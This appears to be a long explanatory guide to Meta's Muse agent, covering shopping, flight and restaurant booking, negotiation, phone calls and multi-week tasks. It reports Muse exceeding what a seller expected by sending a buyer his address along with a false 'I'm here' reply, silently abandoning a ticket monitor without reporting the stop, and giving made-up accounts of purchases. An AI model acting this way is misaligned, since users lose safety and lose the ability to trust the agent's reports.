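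Shopify also made its checkouts easier for agents in general to use. Since 28 September, an agent in a shopper's browser can change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order (McSaveney, 2026, *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*). It does this through WebMCP, which lets a website give agents a set of labelled actions so they don't have to find the right buttons. Shop owners didn't have to switch this on, and Shopify's documentation doesn't describe a way to switch it off. It isn't clear whether Muse uses these tools. If it does, the kettle would be much easier to buy from a small Shopify store than from Amazon.

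### How Meta could earn money from purchases

Zuckerberg hasn't named a percentage or a starting date for the "very small cut" he wants Meta to take from transactions. If the cut were 1%, Meta would earn 80 cents from the $80 kettle. The full free allowance is worth about $20 a week at Meta's cheapest rate for programmers, so someone who used all of it would have to buy $2,000 of goods a week for the cut to cover it. Most people will use far less than the full allowance, and running Muse probably costs Meta less than that rate implies. Even so, Meta would need a great many purchases, or some expensive ones such as holidays, to cover its costs with a cut this small.

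The plan also depends on people letting Muse spend their money. Muse topped Apple's App Store on 22 September, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). But Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it pay for things. Muse can be popular despite this because people can use it to compare kettles and still do the buying themselves, but Meta would earn nothing from those purchases under this plan.

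If shops pay Meta a commission, Meta will also have to decide what Muse does when the best kettle is at a shop that pays none. A user who sees only the final choice would struggle to tell whether a commission had affected it.

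## Can Muse book travel, tickets and appointments?

Muse can book flights, and Meta has prepared it better for these than for any other booking. It can buy tickets through Duffel, a British company whose software connects to airlines' live reservation systems, or on an airline's own website. It has to use its browser to book hotels and holiday homes. Whether it can book restaurants, events and appointments depends largely on which company takes the booking and whether that company accepts agents.

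### Two ways to book a flight

The travel trade publication PhocusWire tried the flight search in launch week by asking Muse for every nonstop flight from Atlanta to London. Muse returned flights from Duffel's inventory and from airlines' own sites. PhocusWire didn't report buying a ticket, so the following account of the process relies on descriptions from the two companies and Muse itself.

To book through Duffel, the user tells Muse where and when they want to go, and Muse sends the request to Duffel's API. Duffel, which says it covers more than 500 airlines, returns current prices. The user picks a flight, confirms the details and approves one payment in Link, which gives the airline a one-time card number. Duffel issues the ticket as the travel agent, but the airline is usually the merchant of record, the company that formally makes the sale and charges the card.

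Muse can book directly with the airline by using the airline's website in its browser, asking the user to step in for logins and approvals. To pay, the user can take over the screen and type in their own card details. This is slower, but it should keep any points or travel insurance that come with the card.

| | Through Duffel | On the airline's website |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Live fares from many airlines together | One airline at a time, and only if the site lets Muse in |
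| Payment | Link, with one approval | Link, or the user's own card typed in by hand |
| When the user steps in | To confirm the flight and approve the payment | The same, plus logins and perhaps a CAPTCHA |
| Cancellations and disruption | Duffel sends alerts, offers self-service inside Muse and has staff available at all hours | The passenger deals with the airline, perhaps with Muse's help |

When PhocusWire asked Muse why anyone would choose Duffel, Muse replied that this "is usually the smoother route". Muse is not a neutral source on Duffel, which is Meta's partner, but the answer is plausible because an API lets Muse book without using the airline's menus and date pickers.

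The choice probably matters most after the purchase. If the airline cancels the flight the night before, someone who booked through Duffel should get a notification and be able to look for a solution in the same chat. Someone who booked directly has to go to the airline. That can be an advantage at the airport, because airline staff sometimes send a travel agent's customers back to the agent.

Steve Domin, Duffel's chief executive, told PhocusWire that fare rules and booking restrictions are Meta's responsibility, and that Meta has safeguards to make sure users understand what they are booking. That is hard to do in a chat window, because the cheapest fares often can't be changed. The purchase protections described earlier cover only physical goods, and Stripe's terms make the user responsible for the agent's mistakes. If Muse takes "next Friday" to mean the wrong week and the user approves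 the booking, the user will probably pay for the change. The dates, the passenger's name and the cancellation rules are worth checking before approving.

The airline's website has also become a less dependable option since the launch. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarised an October report that Delta was stopping agents from booking tickets and that users had met new blocks at Amtrak, the American passenger railway. Delta's largest hub is Atlanta, so anyone repeating PhocusWire's search today might have to buy some of those flights themselves. It isn't clear whether Delta's policy affects bookings through Duffel. The Amtrak blocks may be unintentional. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, explained that security systems can mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies a site's content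 in bulk.

### Hotels, and an Airbnb for eight

Domin said in September that Duffel would add accommodation to Muse, but there is no sign that it has. Duffel already sells hotel rooms and car rentals to other businesses through the same API, so the technology isn't the obstacle. By the end of November it had announced a hotel partnership with Katanox and a deal to supply flights, hotels and cars to the investment app Robinhood, but nothing about hotels in Muse. Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel* described Muse as handling accommodation from start to finish, which could therefore only mean booking through the browser.

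MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*, by an investment newsletter writer, describes a search for lodging on the day after launch. The writer asked Muse for an Airbnb near Mendocino, on the Californian coast, for a family trip of eight adults from 26 to 31 December. Muse opened Airbnb in its browser, entered the destination, dates and number of guests, and read through the results. It then sent what the writer called a wall of text describing several homes.

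The writer thought a user could either accept Muse's suggestion from such a list without looking further, which few people would do with a house for eight, or open and compare the listings, which takes about as long as searching Airbnb directly. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has argued that travel booking needs a more visual kind of search, and this test supports that view. Photographs can show what a bedroom count leaves out, such as that one of the bedrooms is a sofa bed in the hallway. The writer admitted giving Muse much less detail than a real request would need, so a more detailed request might have produced a shorter and better list.

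The writer told Muse to book the first home to see how far it could get. Muse went through the steps until Airbnb asked for payment, and the writer refused to pay. Muse then explained that it couldn't have finished the booking anyway, because Airbnb requires an account and Muse didn't have the login. It should have told the writer much earlier. Muse might have completed the reservation with the login, but the writer didn't test that.

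Muse did better with a follow-up question about whether the same home was cheaper elsewhere. It found two other listings, checked them and reported that both were inactive. A person could ask for this check before every booking, and it is tedious work that few people would miss, unlike choosing a home. Muse was also quick, while Instinct, a rival agent, took an hour to reply to the same Airbnb request. Even so, the writer didn't expect to use Muse to book a hotel, because the existing apps were easier.

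### Restaurant tables

OpenTable is the only restaurant booking service that Engadget named among Muse's connections at launch. It is also one of Meta's partners in Britain, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). Muse should therefore have a direct and permitted way to find a table at restaurants on OpenTable.

Elsewhere, Muse has to use the booking page in its browser. That may work on a small restaurant's own site, but Resy forbids it, and PYMNTS' attempt to book there failed. Resy also deactivates the accounts of people who break its rules and cancels their reservations, so a diner who lets Muse try for one table could lose others they have already booked. Anyone who relies on Resy would do better to book there themselves.

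A successful booking can still go wrong later. Business Quarter points out that restaurants need to know whether an agent can pass on their conditions accurately and handle changes and cancellations. If a restaurant charges $50 a head for a late cancellation and Muse leaves this out of its summary, the diner may not find out about the fee until it appears on their card statement.

### Event tickets

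Muse can connect to Ticketmaster, but it's unclear whether the connection lets it buy tickets or only search for events and look up existing orders. For other ticket sellers it has to use the browser.

Muse is probably most useful for events that won't sell out in minutes, such as a museum exhibition or a midweek play. It can compare dates with the user's calendar, check the total with fees and ask for approval before buying. Popular concerts are harder because ticket sites usually hold seats for only a few minutes, so a user who misses the approval request may lose them. The refund guarantee on Muse purchases excludes tickets. Waiting for tickets to go on sale or drop in price depends on Muse's ability to keep working for days or weeks.

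A US law, the BOTS Act of 2016, also makes it illegal to get around the security measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. An agent buying two seats for its user within the seller's rules shouldn't break this law, but one that evades a block might.

### Appointments

Engadget and Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* listed outside services at launch, none of which specialises in appointments. Muse can find a free hour in a linked calendar, but it has to make the appointment in the browser or, since November, by phone. The table shows what this probably means in practice, based on Muse's known abilities.

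| Appointment | How Muse could make it | What might get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A haircut or car service, with a public booking page | In the browser, without an account | A CAPTCHA, or a deposit that needs approval |
| A doctor or dentist with an online patient account | In the browser, once the user has arranged the login | Security codes, insurance checks, medical questions |
| Any business that takes bookings only by phone | By phone, on a paid plan | The free tier doesn't include calls |

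The only well-documented booking attempt, for the annual physical described earlier, failed at the insurance check. Many clinics would settle such a problem by phone. Paying users can now have Muse call a business to schedule an appointment or make a reservation (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*).

### Why some platforms don't want agents

Restaurants had trouble with booking software well before Muse. BNN Bloomberg (2023) quoted New York restaurateurs who had noticed the same names on large numbers of reservations. Some of these guests never came, and in other cases strangers arrived and seemed nervous about giving a name that wasn't theirs. Brokers were using bots to hoard reservations and resell them. The most successful resellers made thousands of dollars a year, according to Gizmodo's *New York Slams the Brakes on the Enshittification of Restaurant Reservations*.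 When a broker can't find a buyer, the table stays empty and the restaurant loses the evening's income from it.

New York passed a law against unauthorized reservation sales in 2024, and Florida, Illinois and California have followed. Resy says these laws stop third parties from advertising or selling reservations without the restaurant's written consent. It also says that no-shows caused by bots and brokers fell by 90% between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and credits the New York law and its own detection software. The figure comes from Resy's marketing page for restaurants and counts only no-shows by accounts that Resy had shut down. It suggests that Resy got better at removing brokers, but it doesn't show how many tables stood empty overall.

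A personal agent that books one dinner for its owner can cause problems by checking too often, even though it doesn't hoard or resell anything. *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (Jackson, 2026) describes an entrepreneur whom Resy banned in August, before Muse came out. His agent had looked for a table at one New York steakhouse "hundreds of times every hour of the day".

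If that meant 300 times an hour, the man's agent made 7,200 checks a day for one dinner. Resy says it blocked more than 830 million instances of bot traffic in the first quarter of 2025, or about 9.2 million a day. If each check counts as one instance, fewer than 1,300 people with agents like his would match that total, and Muse had 11 million users by November.

Constant checking is also unfair to other diners. A cancelled table goes to whoever sees it first, and a person who looks twice a day can't compete with software that looks every 12 seconds. Jackson notes that this much checking would probably require a premium AI subscription, so the best tables would tend to go to subscribers.

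Some companies also have commercial reasons to block agents. They want to deal with customers directly, and Neely writes that Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data. Meta argues that a business that blocks a personal agent is turning away the customer who sent it. This is a good argument for ordinary bookings. People have always been able to ask a friend or a hotel concierge to reserve a table, and the restaurant gets the same guest either way. An agent could also help people who find booking sites hard to use, such as those with poor eyesight.

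Platforms could allow this kind of booking and still ban the rest. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each website publish a file of rules for agents, just as sites already use robots.txt to tell search engines which pages to skip. Resy could, for instance, allow one reservation per diner per evening and one check every ten minutes. The site could then admit agents that followed the rules and concentrate on blocking those that didn't.

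For this to work, a website has to know which agent is visiting. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes one method, Web Bot Auth, in which an agent proves its identity with a cryptographic signature that others can't fake. In September, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself at all. Until it does, a platform like Resy can't easily distinguish a Muse user booking a table for two from a broker trying to book forty tables.

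## Can Muse negotiate and phone customer service?

Muse can negotiate and phone customer service, but there is better evidence for its phone calls than for its negotiating. Paying users in the United States can have it call a business, wait on hold and talk to whoever answers. Meta says Muse can also negotiate but has published no figures on how much users have saved or earned this way. In the best-documented sale so far, Muse agreed to a low price for a keyboard and sent the buyer to the seller's building while the seller was out.

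### What Meta claimed at launch

Meta wrote in its launch post that Muse can negotiate on a person's behalf. It gave "selling a car for more" and "lowering a bill" as examples of better results for less effort, but didn't say by how much or compared with what.

The comparison matters because many internet and cable companies will offer a discount to almost anyone who phones and threatens to leave. If Muse gets $20 off, the user might have got the same discount by calling. Muse would then have saved the user an unpleasant half hour, which is especially useful to people who would never have called. Similarly, someone selling a car will probably get more by having Muse write to six dealers than by accepting the first offer, but mostly because six dealers are bidding.

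Individual users haven't published figures either. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, wrote in September that Muse had called customer service, worked through the phone menu, waited on hold and resolved the problem with a human representative. That is a success, but the account comes from a Meta employee and doesn't show that Muse can negotiate. Another Meta employee asked Muse to negotiate an internet and cable bill. That call became known for a racist remark by the caller, who was a human contractor, and its effect on the bill was never made public.

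### Lowering an internet bill

Suppose a user pays $95 a month for home internet because an introductory price has run out (all the prices here are invented). A rival offers the same speed for $65 a month plus a $60 installation fee, which comes to $840 over the first year, or $70 a month. The user would also have to wait at home for the installer and send back the old router. If the user values that trouble at about $60, switching costs the equivalent of $75 a month over the first year. The user is therefore better off switching unless the current company lowers its price below $75.

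The company has a limit too, and its representative might be able to go as low as $68 to keep a customer. Any price between $68 and $75 would then suit both sides, and the negotiation would decide how they split the $7 a month, or $84 a year.

Muse might start by quoting the rival's $65 and asking the company to match it. The representative offers $80. Muse declines because $80 is over the limit, and says the user is ready to switch. The representative checks and comes back with $70. If Muse accepts, the user saves $25 a month, or $300 over a year. If Muse had begun by saying the user would stay for $75, the representative would have had little reason to go lower, and the user would have paid $60 more over the year.

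| What Muse should know | What it is for | Should the company hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's limit of $75 | Muse can tell when to refuse | No |
| The rival's $65 offer | It gives the company a reason to cut the price | Yes |
| Whether the user would really leave | Muse can decide whether to mention cancelling | Only if the user would |
| The speed the user needs, and the longest acceptable contract | Muse can turn down a cheaper but worse deal | Yes |
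| That the user works from home and dreads a day offline | It helps to set the limit | No |

The user's willingness to leave is the easiest of these to get wrong. If the user would never switch, Muse can still ask for a discount, but it shouldn't claim that the user is about to cancel, because the representative may believe it and close the account.

The user's price limit is also harder to protect than a password. Muse never has to read a password, but it needs the limit to bargain and could therefore reveal it. Representatives often ask what it would take to keep a customer, and an agent that tries to be helpful may simply answer. An agent with access to the user's email and calendar may also have other information that weakens its position, such as the date of an important video call.

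An offer with a lower price can still be a worse deal. If the representative offers $68 a month for six months and $95 after that, the average over the year is $81.50, and the user would do better to switch providers. Muse would need to ask how long the price lasts, whether the speed changes and what it costs to leave early.

Someone also has to accept the offer. Muse asks for approval before an email or a purchase, but a new contract agreed by phone is not clearly either, so the user should say in the request whether Muse may accept anything under $75 or must check first. If Muse has to check, the representative may not hold the offer until the user replies. Calls also require a subscription, which at $20 a month would use up most of a $25 monthly saving. Someone who subscribed for one month, made the call and cancelled would keep $280 of the $300.

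### What experiments with bargaining agents found

Muse hasn't taken part in any published bargaining experiment, but researchers have tested other AI agents in similar roles.

Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models bargain with each other over 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The seller knew the product's wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget that ranged from generous to unrealistically low. Some models got clearly better deals than others. But buyers sometimes agreed to prices above their budget or, when the budget was generous, paid more than the asking price, and sellers sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost. In the internet example, going over budget would mean Muse accepting $80 despite a limit of $75.

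In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees, who were given $100 each. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, and the employees exchanged the items. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model got better prices, typically by a few dollars an item, but the people with the weaker one didn't seem to notice they were doing worse. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference to the prices.

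This makes Meta's claim believable, since an agent can haggle over a second-hand bicycle. But a cable company's representative has a script, a fixed set of discounts and a lot of practice, and is harder to bargain with than a colleague's agent. Older models made the mistakes in the 2025 experiment, and Muse Spark 1.3 may well make fewer. The most useful finding for a Muse user is probably that people can't easily tell when their agent has bargained badly. For example, someone whose bill falls from $95 to $80 will probably be pleased and won't know that $70 was available.

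### The keyboard sale on Facebook Marketplace

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. Within a day, Muse had agreed to a price and a pickup with a buyer Robb didn't know and given the buyer the address, and the buyer had come to Robb's building at night, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026).

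*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from a screenshot of Muse's own account of the incident. The buyer arrived at around 9:15pm and sent several messages. At 9:27, an automatic reply from Robb's account said "Yep I'm here!", although he wasn't. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer and offered to try again another day. Robb, who described the price as "lowball", told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without asking him.

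Meta executive David Singleton contacted Robb and said publicly that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse was following instructions and had "correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, at that stage, the screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

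Robb had entered the address himself as the pickup location and had approved automatic replies, according to Business Insider reporting cited in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026). EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* reports that he had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages and later learned from Meta that this covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said that Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

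Meta and Robb can both be right. Muse had permission to send messages, and it sent the address and the invitation in messages. But a single setting covered both "yes, it's still available" and "come to my home tonight", which most people would regard as very different things to agree to. The review also doesn't cover the false reply telling a buyer that the seller was home, which would be a mistake under any permission setting.

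This is one confirmed case, and Meta hasn't said how many "similar reports" it received. Nobody was hurt, Robb's building has security, and he and the buyer later made up. The same thing could go much worse for someone who lives alone. Anyone selling through Muse can reduce the risk by naming a public meeting place, as Arntz recommends, and by leaving automatic sending off. Giving Muse a minimum price and telling it to check before agreeing to any meeting would also help.

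### How phone calls went from a test to a paid feature

Meta's employees began testing Muse's phone calls in August 2026, and Meta gradually gave the feature to some users in the days after the 8 September launch. On 16 September Ryan Fox, the principal engineer on Muse, announced that Meta had expanded the test of "outbound calls to US businesses". By 24 September, ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) listed customer service calls among Muse's abilities, although many users still didn't have the feature.

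Meta released Muse's calling feature more widely on 12 November, to anyone in the United States with a paid subscription. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) lists restaurants, insurance providers and cable companies among the businesses Muse can call. Muse can make reservations, schedule appointments, wait on hold and deal with customer service. During the September test, people also used it to check whether a shop had an item in stock and collect quotes from contractors. After a call, Muse sends the user a summary and a transcript.

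Muse can call only American businesses, and Meta hasn't announced plans for personal calls. The law may be one reason for this restriction. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the rules for robocalls, which generally require consent before such a call to a home or mobile phone. Grok Bot, a rival agent, calls individuals only if they have agreed to it.

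Some technically confident users can also have Muse make calls through Bland, a company that sells AI phone calls to other businesses. Bland publishes instructions for connecting its service to Muse through an API. The user enters a Bland key through Muse's secure prompt and can then ask for a call in the chat. A separate Bland plan gives Muse its own American number, which it can also use to receive calls and send texts.

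### Does Muse say that it is an AI?

Meta hasn't published a clear rule on this. The best evidence is a complaint from an employee who tried to have Muse call an insurance company during the test. The employee wrote that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI", according to *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Muse may have introduced itself as an AI, or the representative may have recognised the voice as artificial.

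Meta has to choose whether Muse says at once that it is an AI. If it does, some businesses will hang up, perhaps because they take it for a robocall, but if it doesn't, the person who answers may feel tricked on finding out. Users who want Muse to disclose this can add "Say that you're an AI assistant calling for me" to the request. Bland's sample request tells Muse to introduce itself as "my assistant", which doesn't make clear whether the caller is a person or an AI.

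### Security questions

A restaurant needs only a name and a time to book a table, but an internet company usually asks callers to prove they are the account holder. It may ask for an account number, a PIN, the last four digits of a Social Security number or a code it has just sent to the customer's phone. Meta hasn't explained in detail how Muse handles these checks, so what follows is inferred from how such calls normally work.

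Muse could find the account number on an old bill in the user's email. The PIN is more of a problem because somebody has to say it out loud on the phone. Secure storage can't help with that, since Muse would have to know the PIN, which might then appear in the transcript. If the company texts a code, the user would have to be available to pass it on within a minute or two, which removes some of the benefit of having Muse make the call.

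Some companies also refuse to discuss an account with anyone except its owner, whether the caller is an AI or a spouse. Many let the owner name an authorised person in advance, but their forms probably have no place for an AI agent. Muse's failure at an online insurance check, described earlier, suggests that it could fail on these calls too.

Calls that don't involve an account are therefore safer for now. If the user wants Muse to call their bank or insurer, it makes sense to stay near the phone and change any PIN Muse has used.

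### The human concierge test

In the week of 14 September, Meta began passing some employees' call requests to contractors in call centres, who phoned the business and worked through the errand. It called this a "human concierge", or "human agent calls". Meta switched the feature on for half of its employees, and those who didn't want it could join an opt-out group. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reported on 22 September that Meta told staff in an internal post that Muse "no longer works alone" and asked them to keep the test confidential. Reuters also reported on the test that day.

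Many of the objections were about privacy. "We are one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers," one employee wrote. Meta assured staff that the contractors had received a lot of data-safety training, and another employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Employees also warned that the calls undercut Meta's promise that each person's data stays on their own virtual computer. Isolating data in a Secure VM does little to protect it once a contractor can see it on screen.

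The lack of disclosure made this worse. According to one employee, a tester learned only after the call that a human had made it, and worried about information they had shared when they thought they were dealing with an AI. Someone might well tell an AI agent about a medical problem so that it can book the right appointment, but not want a stranger in a call centre to read about it. Others worried about how using human callers would look. One asked Meta to at least let users choose whether a human could make their calls, and predicted headlines saying that Muse "is actually independent contractors".

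An employee who had requested a call about an internet and cable bill read the transcript and found that the contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating. A vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs apologised and promised that the contractor would not work on any Meta project again. She admitted that "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosure, and said that Meta had "rolled back this feature" for now.

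Publicly, Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said the response from employees had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to gather feedback so that Meta could add safety and privacy protections before a release. He said Meta would launch the feature only "when it's ready and with the proper disclosures". Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, noted that Roberts didn't say what the disclosures would be or who would get them.

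The posts that reporters saw are hard to reconcile with the description "overwhelmingly positive", although people with complaints are more likely to post. All the documented calls made by humans were for employees, who had at least received an announcement. It is unclear whether contractors have made any calls for paying customers since November.

The only published figures on how well the calls work come from the vice president's defence of the test. She wrote that some tests suggested human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. The high human rate suggests that security questions didn't stop many of the test calls, since a contractor isn't the account holder either. Perhaps most of the calls were for haircuts and restaurant tables. Meta was still working on the AI's performance in September.

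Meta had tried something similar in 2015, when it was still called Facebook and began testing M, a Messenger assistant with human "trainers" behind it. Facebook never automated more than about 30% of M's work, and closed it in 2018. Other companies have hidden their human workers from customers or investors. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) gives the example of Nate, a shopping app that claimed to complete purchases with AI. According to the US Department of Justice, hundreds of call-centre workers in the Philippines and Romania were completing many of the purchases by hand. Meta's test with Muse was much smaller, and the company stopped it within about a week.

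### How Google's calling features compare

Google has offered AI phone calls for longer. In July 2025, it let everyone in the United States ask its AI to call local businesses about prices and availability, according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Can Now Make Phone Calls*. The feature worked from Google Search and covered only certain types of business, such as pet groomers, dry cleaners and car repair shops.

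Google's closest match to Muse is Call for Me, which runs on Gemini models and can also book tables and talk to customer service. It works only on certain Pixel phones in the United States, while Muse subscribers can use an iPhone or any recent Android phone. But Call for Me has two advantages for a difficult call. It uses the customer's own phone number, which a company may recognise, and the customer can follow a live transcript and take over at any time. If the representative asks for a PIN, the customer can say it without giving it to the AI. It isn't clear whether Muse lets users join a call in the same way.

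Google also has a more modest feature called Hold for Me, which waits on hold and alerts the customer to take over when a representative is ready. The representative hears a short message that the call is being recorded, and the audio and transcript don't go to Google unless the customer shares them, according to Google's *Learn how Hold for Me & Direct My Call keeps your data secure*. For a call to a bank, this may work better than having an agent handle the whole call, because most people mainly want to avoid the wait, and agents are worst at the security questions.

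## How does Muse turn a long-term goal into a plan and keep working on it?

The user states a goal, and Muse drafts a plan, fits it around the user's time and budget, and carries out the parts it can. It keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or it needs approval. Meta calls this turning "long-term goals into action plans". Testers have found Muse good at regular jobs such as a news digest, but it did badly when a Meta employee asked it to watch for tickets. Muse is about three months old, so nobody has yet followed a year-long plan to the end.

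### A year-long exercise plan

ABC News gave a year-long exercise plan and a new business as examples of long-term goals for Muse at launch. Suppose someone who can jog for ten minutes wants to run a 10 km race a year from now. They have three free evenings a week and $300 to spend.

The table divides the plan into advice, reminders and actions. It is inferred from Muse's known abilities and doesn't record a real test.

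| Step | When | Type of help | What Muse needs from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a schedule of three runs a week that slowly get longer | Week 1 | Advice | Fitness, past injuries, free evenings |
| Put the first month's runs in the calendar | Week 1 | Action | Permission to change the calendar |
| Recommend running shoes | Week 1 | Advice | Size and budget |
| Buy the shoes | Week 1 | Action | Approval of the purchase |
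| Send a message before each run | Three times a week | Reminder | A convenient time |
| Ask how the week went | Every Sunday | Reminder | An honest answer, or access to Apple Health |
| Move Thursday's run because of a work dinner | When the calendar changes | Action | Permission to change the calendar |
| Make the schedule easier after two weeks of flu | Perhaps week 11 | Advice | To know about the flu |
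| Check whether race entries have opened | Daily from month six | Action | The name of the race |
| Enter the race | When entries open | Action | Approval of the fee, and answers to any medical questions |

An ordinary chatbot could probably give equally good advice, but Muse also handles the calendar and the shopping, and follows up with the user. The follow-up may be the most useful part, because people often abandon exercise plans and an ordinary chatbot won't ask why they missed Tuesday's run.

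In its launch post, Meta promised that Muse would adjust a training plan "as the rest of someone's life shifts". If a work dinner conflicts with a run, Muse only has to check the calendar and find another free evening. Flu is harder to adjust for, because if Apple Health shows no runs for two weeks, the user may have been ill, lost interest or forgotten to charge their watch. Each calls for a different response, so Muse should ask before it rewrites the schedule. It also can't examine a sore knee, so some of the most important decisions are for the user and perhaps a doctor to make.

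### How the work continues after the app closes

Muse runs on the Secure VM, so it can keep working on a job when the phone is off. For example, it could spend an hour overnight comparing 30 races and have a shortlist ready by breakfast.

The Sunday check-in is a scheduled task. Meta doesn't explain in its launch post how Muse handles these, but agents generally save an instruction and a time to run it. At that time, the software starts the model and gives it the instruction and any notes from earlier runs. The model doesn't run continuously between check-ins, so it relies on those notes. If the user mentioned a sore knee in March and it never got into the notes, the model won't account for it in the April schedule.

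Monitoring works similarly, except that the agent repeatedly opens a page and compares it with what was there before, until something changes. How long it should wait between checks depends on the job. Race entries often stay open for weeks, so checking once a day is enough, but a returned concert ticket may sell within a minute.

An overnight job can also stall while it waits for the user's approval. If Muse finds the right shoes at 3am, it can't pay for them without that approval, and the payment request described earlier will expire long before most people wake up. Overnight work is best suited to research, with purchases left for the morning.

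### What the free tier allows

According to Radochia, the free tier allows 100 million tokens a week, the $20 plan allows 500 million, and the $100 plan allows 3 billion. Radochia's own Muse did the eBay and email jobs described earlier and searched the web for news every couple of hours. Together, these jobs used about 6% of the weekly allowance per day, or 42% over a full week. Most people could run several regular jobs like these without paying.

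Frequent monitoring can use a lot of tokens. If the model uses 10,000 tokens each time it reads a page (the real figure will vary a lot), one check a minute comes to 1,440 checks and 14.4 million tokens a day, which would use up the free allowance in a week. One check every 15 minutes would use about 7% of it over the same period. Muse could also write a small program to watch the page and start the model only when something changes, which would use almost no tokens. It isn't clear how often Muse writes such programs.

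The exercise plan uses very little of the allowance. Even if every reminder and check-in used 200,000 tokens, four a week would take less than 1% of it. Meta doesn't explain in its launch post what happens to scheduled tasks when the allowance runs out, so a user with an important one may want to check the meter in the app.

### What Meta's employees found

Meta employees tested Muse before the launch and described the results in internal posts. Reuters saw some of those posts and reported on them in *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent* (2026), which ran in The Jerusalem Post.

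One employee who had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly found "many failure modes that made it unreliable". Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, which would give it about a 1% chance of seeing a ticket that was equally likely to appear at any moment of the day. It silently ignored other errors and sometimes switched the monitoring off "for no apparent reason".

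Muse's failure to report that it had stopped is worse than the stop itself, because someone who hears nothing will assume that there are no tickets. If Muse had reported the problem, the employee could have restarted it or watched the page themselves.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept having to log back in, sometimes several times within a few minutes. Reuters didn't specify whether he was losing access to Muse itself or to an account Muse was using. Losing access to an account would disrupt a long task more, because Muse can't continue with that account until the user signs in again, and the user may be asleep.

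Another employee was delighted with how much Muse helped with the logistics of a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia, and called it "the third participant". This is the most encouraging of the employee accounts for long tasks, since a trip like that involves many arrangements that affect one another. But the couple were presumably there to notice when something went wrong, so their trip is weaker evidence that Muse can run a ticket monitor, which has to work with nobody watching.

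These few posts describe Muse as it was around the launch, and Meta may have fixed the monitoring since. No one has published a repeat of the ticket experiment.

### Longer use since the launch

*I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent* (Tan, 2026), a New York Times article, describes the longest detailed trial by an outsider, which lasted two weeks. Tan connected Muse to email and bank accounts and gave it dozens of everyday tasks, including grocery orders, meetings and fantasy football line-ups. Tan called Muse the most useful AI app they had ever used.

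In one of these tasks, Muse phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the member ID, answered a security question and waited on hold. About ten minutes after Tan had asked for the call, Muse rang back and connected Tan to the representative. Meta had promised that Muse would work this way, doing the tedious part alone and returning when it needs the person.

Radochia was also happy with Muse after a week. A writer for Tom's Guide, in *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* (2026), was surprised by how well it handled all ten. Most of the jobs in these reviews were short or repeated every day, so users would soon notice a mistake and it would do little harm. The reviews are good evidence that Muse can handle the reminders in the exercise plan, but weaker evidence that it can manage a project in which the work in month eight depends on the work in month two.

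Further problems came to light in November, when Reuters reviewed more internal posts and found that Muse had given employees made-up information about purchases and sent them chats apparently meant for other people, according to *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026). *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes how Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Meta called the cases isolated incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *An extreme privacy violation*.

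A nudge to go running is welcome because the user asked for it, but an unprompted message like the Signal reminder about a sister can be unnerving. The invented purchases matter more for long projects, because the user relies on Muse's reports to know what it has done. If Muse reports that it has entered the race, the user should look for the organiser's confirmation email.

### Why long tasks are harder

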